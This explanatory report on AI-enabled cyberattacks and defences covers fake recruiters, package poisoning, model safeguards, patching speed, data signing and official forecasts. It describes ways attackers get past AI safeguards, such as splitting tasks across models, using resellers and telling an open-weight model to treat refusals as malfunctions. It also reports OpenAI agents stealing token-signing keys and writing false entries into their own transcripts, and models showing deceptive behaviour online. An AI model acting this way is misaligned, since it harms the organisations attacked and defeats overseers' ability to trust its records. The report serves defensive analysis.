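Fake content in a public channel can let an attacker into a private network if somebody inside runs it or acts on it. In 2026, a suspected North Korean group got into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe this way by posing as recruiters. Its profile photographs carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images. The group invited employees to a meeting on a fake video-call site, with instructions to run a "diagnostic" script that gave the attackers initial access.

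Google has not said how many profiles the group made or how many employees it approached. The effect is much clearer than for most influence campaigns, because the attackers reached the companies' internal code. Hindustan Times reports that they then created access tokens named after Microsoft Copilot, so their activity would look like that of a familiar AI tool. The AI-made photographs probably helped only a little, because fake recruiters existed before image generators did, though a generated face can't be traced to a real person's profile.

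Language models also help with the conversation that follows. Google reported in February that attackers were using AI to research their targets and build rapport before phishing them. North Korean workers who apply for jobs under false identities use language models to write their CVs and sound convincing in interviews. If a company hires one of them, it gives that worker an account and permissions, possibly including write access to its records.

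Humans still direct the operations that are known in any detail. They choose the targets and goals and often supply the accounts and servers, while AI writes the text, makes the images and increasingly runs the accounts. The two influence platforms would automate much of the daily work, but the contractor behind the larger one planned to sell it to governments, which would presumably choose the message. An agent can complete an online survey alone, as Westwood's did, but a person still has to decide to falsify the results.

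Once a fake package is accepted, it can steal credentials that let attackers publish many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group whose malicious packages steal access tokens from the automated systems that developers use to build and publish software. With a stolen token, the group can publish an altered version of a genuine package under the real owner's name. That version passes automated trust checks, and companies that would never install a package from an unknown publisher may receive it as a routine update.

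## Defences and how well they hold

If an attacker uses a commercial AI model, its developer can try to stop the attack before it reaches a victim. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most add separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers. They can also close accounts or restrict their most capable models to people they trust.

### Safeguards on the model

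GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried eight wordings of a request would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once will often work again, and repeated refusals may draw attention to an account. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

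OpenAI has also made its safeguards better at connecting requests from separate conversations. This makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into small jobs, as GTG-1002 did. But an attacker can still spread the jobs across several companies' models so that no single developer sees the whole attack.

Closing an attacker's account stops them only until they find another. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC found some attackers reach AI models through illegal resellers. The developer sees only the reseller's account, and if the developer closes it, the attacker can move to a different reseller. Thieves who run models on a victim's cloud account are similarly hard to ban.

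OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its level for models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Ordinary customers can use these models, so a safeguard failure matters much more than it did with weaker models.

Restricting access to a model is probably more effective than relying on refusals, because attackers can't try new wordings on a model they can't reach. At launch, Anthropic invited only around 40 organisations to Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes a similar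 OpenAI programme that admits only verified researchers and organisations working in defence.

Restrictions can also exclude defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that a US export ban in June 2026 cut off users outside the country from Anthropic's most powerful models. Shortly before, British officials had been using such models to look for flaws in their own software.

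None of these measures constrains someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The developer can't see the user's requests and has no account to close. The model's refusals come from its parameters, so the user can remove them by retraining it. Operation Snowball's operator apparently didn't need to retrain the model, because telling it to treat refusals as malfunctions was enough. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders some months to prepare.

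### Keeping intruders out

The NCSC published advice alongside the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. It told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, fix flaws within hours, protect logins and administrator accounts, watch continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and restore systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this is new. Most of the advice addresses the ordinary weaknesses that AI agents have exploited so far.

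An agent scanning the internet can't easily attack a server that accepts connections only from staff who have already logged in elsewhere, for example through a virtual private network (VPN). But a shop's website has to stay public, and a VPN is also software that can be reached from the internet and may have flaws. Organisations also lose track of the systems they own. In the Cairn campaign, agents attacked one large company through a control panel they found in public records. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to keep a record of every exposed system and who owns it.

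The PaperCut campaign, which attacked hundreds of organisations only days after researchers had made working exploits, shows why the NCSC wants fixes within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. That is much faster, but eight days would still have been too slow for PaperCut.

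Some equipment can't be updated. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any exposed systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC says they should assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

Passkeys protect against stolen and guessed passwords. A passkey is a secret key that the user's device or password manager holds. To log in, the device uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the website. It signs only for the website's real address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. But passkeys do not protect the login token that a website issues afterwards. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents stole the keys that systems used to sign such tokens and used them to create their own tokens. Programs also usually log in to other programs with stored keys, which an intruder can copy.

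Organisations can also separate their networks, so that an intruder in the office can't reach the accounts database or the factory. The first version of Mythos Preview never got past the office-like parts of the Cooling Tower range, which suggests that separation can stop a weaker agent. In Zero Energy, three separate account systems did not stop the Astra models from taking over the research network, although the misconfigured router helped them. Staff usually need some way to move data between networks, and an attacker can use it too, as Stuxnet did with removable drives. Separation still slows an attacker down, which helps if somebody is watching.

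### Noticing an intruder in time

Haigh thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but according to Diario TI, he warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time. There is little experimental evidence on whether they would. In April 2026, AISI said it wanted to test models against real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Eight months later, Zero Energy still had nobody to respond to attacks, and the Fudan University team's simulated defender was much simpler than a security team. Researchers have also begun to put AI agents on both sides of a cyber range, and the AI defenders have not reliably kept the attackers out.

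Exercises with human defenders are much larger, but they do not yet include AI attackers. In NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, about 1,800 people spent seven days defending simulated versions of their own countries' systems against human hackers. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of Ireland's two teams lost control of its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other never lost control. A lead planner confirmed that the exercise did not use AI, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026). The exercise therefore shows that trained people can recover quickly from an attack they expect, but it did not test whether they could keep up with hundreds of AI agents.

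Hugging Face and Perplexity noticed when AI agents attacked them, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report did not. So an agent that is easy to detect can still succeed, because many organisations aren't looking for one.

Monitoring is also much better at finding a break-in than at finding false data. Security software looks for malicious programs, unusual logins and scanning. If an intruder uses a clerk's stolen account to enter a false invoice through the normal accounting program, the entry may look like the clerk's ordinary work, so somebody has to check the invoice itself.

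### Where systems actually use signatures

A digital signature exposes any change made after signing, but many systems that could use signatures don't. Many industrial controllers communicate through Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that has no way to check who sent a message. Anyone who can reach such a controller over the network can send it commands, and anyone who can intercept its readings can replace them. A secure version has existed since 2018, but much of the installed equipment does not support it. Authentication is optional in DNP3, which many electricity and water companies use. OPC UA, a newer protocol, can sign and encrypt messages, but operators can turn this off.

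Hospitals are in a similar position, since signing medical scans is optional and Mirsky's team had never seen a hospital do it.

Internet routing security has made more progress. Networks announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to, and for decades a network could easily claim a block that belonged to somebody else. Under RPKI, the holder of a block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Since 2024, these records have covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still very common form of internet address. The records help only where other networks check them. They also cover only the network at the end of a route and not the path to it, so an attacker can still pretend to be a step on the way to the right network.

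A signed record can also be false. In January 2024, an intruder used a stolen, very weak password to log in to the registry account of Orange Spain, an internet provider, and published false routing records for its addresses. The signatures were valid, so networks that checked them rejected Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost internet access for several hours. The attack depended on these checks, because networks that ignored the records would have kept accepting the genuine routes. A person did this, but an AI agent with the same password could have done it. The account did not use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity and would probably have stopped the intruder.

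For photographs and video, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed labels that record how a file was made and edited. Some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators add these labels. But they are optional, many websites remove them when a user uploads a file, and screenshots don't include them, so most genuine pictures have no label and a forger can leave it off. A valid label can also mislead. In 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image from another source.

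### Other checks on the data

An append-only log lets people add entries but not quietly change old ones. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An intruder who controls the only copy could recalculate the whole chain, so somebody outside the organisation also has to keep a recent fingerprint. Chrome and Safari reject most website certificates that do not appear in public append-only logs, which lets a website's owner notice a certificate somebody else has obtained in the site's name.

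Such a log can't verify that a new entry is true, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from adding false entries to their own transcripts.

A second sensor that the attacker can't reach can expose a false reading, as customers' electricity meters did in Xia's simulations. Many factories have a separate safety system that uses its own sensors and shuts the plant down in dangerous conditions. But attackers can target this system too. In 2017, attackers reached safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia over the network and reprogrammed them. A fault in the altered controllers then shut the plant down, which revealed the attack.

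Organisations can also compare their records with someone else's, which accountants call reconciliation. In February 2016, hackers inside Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders for nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their malware altered the bank's local records and suppressed the printed confirmations, so the staff had nothing to compare. The New York bank blocked most of the orders, and another bank queried a $20 million transfer because of a misspelled name. But $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The hackers had acted just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and queries from New York went unanswered. The attack used no AI. A language model would probably have spelled the name correctly, but the New York bank would still have checked the orders it blocked.

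A person can also confirm an unusual instruction by another route, for example by calling a supplier about new bank details. The call has to go to a number the company already had, because the attacker may answer a number given in the message. Voice-cloning software now makes it easier for the attacker to sound like the supplier.

Offline backups let an organisation restore data that an attacker has destroyed. They are less useful against false data, because backups copy false records along with true ones. If a hospital keeps 30 daily backups and discovers an altered record 40 days after the change, all 30 contain the alteration. The hospital also needs some much older copies, and it has to work out when the change happened so that restoring the record doesn't undo genuine updates.

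### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), though their severity was not disclosed.

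Fixes have come much more slowly than reports of flaws. By May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to its figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Open-source projects publish their code, and volunteers maintain many of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the later figures.

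| Date in 2026 | Findings reported by Anthropic | Listed in its public ledger | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | – | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

By November, only about 0.6 per cent of the findings in Anthropic's ledger were marked as fixed. This makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not told them about most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) leaves out duplicates, withdrawn findings and those Anthropic had yet to report. Of the remaining 5,083 findings, 217, or about 4 per cent, were marked as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally. VulnCheck also counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that had an official reference number, which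 maintainers usually publish together with a fix.

Much of the delay comes from checking. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine. Both results could be accurate, because people had already checked the findings behind Anthropic's figure, but a maintainer who receives unchecked reports may find that far fewer are genuine.

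VulnCheck also argues that the danger has been exaggerated, since attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence, because a programme that finds flaws before attackers do should find ones that nobody has exploited. VulnCheck itself sells information about software flaws. Still, outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects to the missing details and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it withholds details so that users have time to update before attackers can exploit the flaws. That is a good reason for delay, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's account in the meantime.

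Companies that scan their own code seem to fix flaws faster than open-source maintainers do. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports 2,100 fixes in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a service that scans businesses' code and proposes fixes. These businesses have paid staff who know the code and can change it, while an open-source maintainer may be a lone volunteer working through reports from strangers.

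In 2026, teams at nine British public organisations met weekly for a month to scan the government's published code with AI models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings at a cost of £13,000 in model tokens, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. In one case, anyone could have made a project's automated systems run code by posting a specially written comment on its public page. An attacker could then have stolen access tokens and perhaps manipulated the project's approvals, which would have given an outsider a route to write access.

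The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre claims only that the critical ones were fixed, though some news reports say the government fixed them all. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* later reported that a pilot called Project Dromos had found over 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, and that all the critical ones had been fixed.

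The British teams also found that many near-frontier and frontier models were about equally good at scanning code when people had organised the work well. This helps defenders who can't use the most restricted models. It also means that restricting Mythos may have delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped, since they can organise a weaker model's work too.

### Attackers, defenders and the time to install a fix

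Optimists argue that defenders can find most flaws first. They have the source code of their own software, they can test it openly, and AI developers often give them new models early. One fix can also protect everyone who installs it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the models are already finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover.

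The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit group, expects attackers to gain more than defenders, at least in the near term, because organisations designed their update procedures for a time when attacks came more slowly. A published fix can even help attackers until it is installed, as every one gave the exploit_agent system a new flaw to attack.

Defence depends heavily on speed. In a simple model, every system has the same chance of receiving a fix in any given hour, and the average wait is T. The share still unfixed after time t is then e^(−t/T).

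| Average time to install a fix | Unfixed when attacks start after 4 days | After 1 day | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 8 days | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| 12 hours | under 0.1% | 14% | 72% |

If the British government's times of 50 and eight days were averages of this kind, the cut from 50 to eight would have removed about a third of the targets in an attack that started after four days, but almost none in an attack that started after four hours. Real organisations do worse than the model in one respect, because they usually have a few forgotten machines that never get the fix.

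Finding more flaws also means more updates to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC has warned of a surge in urgent fixes. A company with twice as many fixes to install, but without twice the staff, may take longer on average to install them. Flaw-finding programmes therefore help companies that update automatically, but could leave slower ones more exposed for a while, as attackers learn about previously unknown flaws.

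Automation could help slow organisations catch up, but defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the obstacle is mostly organisational. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent that does so causes an outage, which in a hospital or power station could be as harmful as the attack. The NCSC therefore suggests automating the lowest-risk tasks first, often those where the AI only advises a person. It is also building Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as a five-year programme, so much of it may arrive after the open-weight models Haigh expects in 2027.

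The balance will probably differ between organisations. A large software company that can find a flaw, fix it and update its own servers the same day may well become safer. A water company with twenty-year-old controllers gains little from a fix it can't install, and those controllers often can't sign their readings. The company can still take the controllers off the internet and add a separate gauge with its own connection.

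## Expert judgements and forecasts

The tests and incidents do not show how likely an AI agent is to succeed against an ordinary company, so officials have had to estimate it. Peter Haigh did so in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published with the Zero Energy results on 1 December. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

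His judgement is about ordinary networks with the security practices the NCSC commonly finds, and he did not claim reliable success against hardened ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He did not say what share of networks the models could get into, and his statement would be true whether it was 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

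Haigh also expects open-weight models of similar ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a comparable open-weight model would arrive between January and March 2027. AISI acknowledges that the gap may not hold after the jumps of spring 2026, but even a full year's gap would fit Haigh's forecast, since it would end in September 2027.

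The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more reassuring in February. It reported no real-world end-to-end attacks, which was accurate on the evidence available at the time. The Hugging Face break-in came five months later, so that finding was out of date by August. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

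### How earlier forecasts fared

In its formal assessments, the NCSC uses words that stand for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" 95 or more. Haigh's "perhaps likely" comes from a blog post and may not follow this scale.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. The prediction about existing methods has held up well, but the one about volume and impact is hard to check because the NCSC's incident counts don't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Its annual reviews count 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the next year and, according to ITPro, 80 in the year to August 2026. Serious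 incidents rose sharply within the forecast period, then fell just as sharply while AI models were improving quickly.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The Hugging Face break-in 14 months later was fully automated and used previously unknown flaws. Strictly, the forecast was about criminals and states, neither of which was behind this break-in. Even if it counts as a miss, one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave the event a 30 per cent chance, because such events should happen about three times in ten.

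The same assessment also predicted, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". This prediction has held up less well, because the attacker whose sessions OALABS recovered had little skill and left most of the work to Claude. But the assessment was right that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws in systems that lacked the latest fixes, as happened in the PaperCut campaign. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

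In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the most underappreciated threat was AI finding more flaws than people could sort through and fix (The Independent, *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*). Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed flaws a year later bore out his warning.

AISI has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two did, and they succeeded in every completed run, so the prediction was not close. The range might have gone unsolved for longer if one of its routers had not been misconfigured. This partly excuses the prediction, since AISI presumably made it about the network it meant to build.

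AISI also underestimated how fast cyber time horizons were growing. It cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and new models then exceeded that trend too. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards.

All three forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. This could be bad luck, since a forecaster equally likely to guess too slow or too fast would have three misses in the same direction a quarter of the time. The misses are also related, because a single burst of progress could cause all three. They are still a reason to suspect that AISI's next forecast will also be too slow.

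Government ministers used AISI's figures in a letter to businesses on 15 April 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, the ministers said AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. AISI measures the length of task a model can complete, and a doubling of that length does not mean twice as many successful attacks. Like Haigh's post, the letter relied on AISI's tests, so it is not separate evidence of rapid progress.

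In a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote of AI's effect on attack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This warning is too vague to score because the agencies didn't define an event that would show whether they were right.

### Forecasts that have not come due

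In November 2026, the NCSC called it highly likely that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a broader NCSC forecast that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure over the same period. Also in November 2026, Switzerland confirmed that attackers using AI agents had broken into two critical infrastructure operators, so a single such break-in would no longer be surprising.

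It may be hard to tell whether the ransomware forecast has come true, because "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that a model wrote or one that queries a model while it runs, and victims often don't know what the attacker used. On 27 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to some of its online services, which it later attributed to a cyberattack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not identified the tools and that its statement is not a completed forensic finding.

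### The case for doubt

Sceptics can cite the NCSC's records. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the agency's 2026 annual review, which found that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and even state-linked intruders often relied on flaws that already had a fix. IBTimes UK reports that, in the NCSC's view, the agents used in the AI-assisted attacks since September also exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, though they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

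The tests also leave out parts of a real attack that might stop an agent. In April, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Zero Energy only partly resolved this, because it had no security team. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace anyone monitoring the network.

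Many of the people warning about these attacks, at AI and security companies and elsewhere, benefit from doing so. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations as partly a "market opportunity". Government agencies have an interest too, since the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) combines its forecast with a call for urgent investment in resilience. These interests are a good reason to discount claims that outsiders can't check, but a weaker reason to discount claims from AISI, which doesn't sell security products and published the mistakes in its own test.

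The finding about new classes of attack offers limited reassurance, because the strong claim could be true without a new class. Stuxnet combined a break-in with fake readings nearly twenty years ago. The NCSC's review also covers only the year to 31 August 2026, so it ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

### The case for worry

AISI calls its results a floor. In a passage quoted by Engadget, it says the new behaviour it saw in the Astra models suggests that their abilities "likely exceed" what it reported. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but it concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws.

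As AI attacks get cheaper, a low success rate gives less protection. Suppose the sceptics are right that the Zero Energy results greatly overstate the models' abilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra would get into only one real company in twenty. At the median cost of $168 a run, the average cost per successful break-in would be about $3,400, less than the roughly $5,000 in tokens that one criminal used against online shops. At the same success rate, GPT-6 Astra, which costs $429 a run, would need about $8,600. This calculation assumes that the attacker can get around the model's safeguards and that a failed attempt loses the attacker nothing but the tokens. The second assumption is less true for a forger who needs one particular organisation's records.

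Shared software makes the problem worse, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. In a speech reported by The Straits Times, he said attackers could now find and exploit them "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

Sceptics and worried officials could both accept that agents get into neglected networks and that a good security team would often stop them. Much of their disagreement is about how many organisations have such a team. The evidence on this supports the officials' concern. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations in a year that an attacker may have compromised them.

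### Judgements that include false data

The forecasts above are about intrusion. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment explicitly leaves out influence operations, and AISI's prediction for Zero Energy concerned recovering an administrator's password hash. "Perhaps likely" is therefore at most an upper limit for the strong claim, not an estimate of it, because an agent can't break in and falsify records more often than it breaks in.

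Official statements that mention intrusion and deception together are less specific. After the incidents during AI tests in the summer of 2026, Whitehouse warned in an NCSC statement about models taking "unsanctioned actions" and, in some cases, showing "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. He was describing past events and did not say how likely an agent was to get false data accepted.

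Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), lists deceptive behaviour, data compromise and cascading failures across connected systems among the risks of AI agents. It does not forecast an attack, and "data compromise" can mean theft as well as alteration. ASD is warning about agents that organisations install themselves, whereas the strong claim is about AI systems that break in. A company may give an agent write access to its accounts, so the agent would not need to break in to add false data. An attacker who could manipulate the agent's instructions might then use that access.

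The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, AI-assisted false data will come mainly from groups that already have a use for it, such as the Iran-linked hackers who manipulated the displays of American industrial controllers. This judgement does not cover AI agents that act without an attacker's instructions, such as the OpenAI agents that put false entries in their own transcripts.
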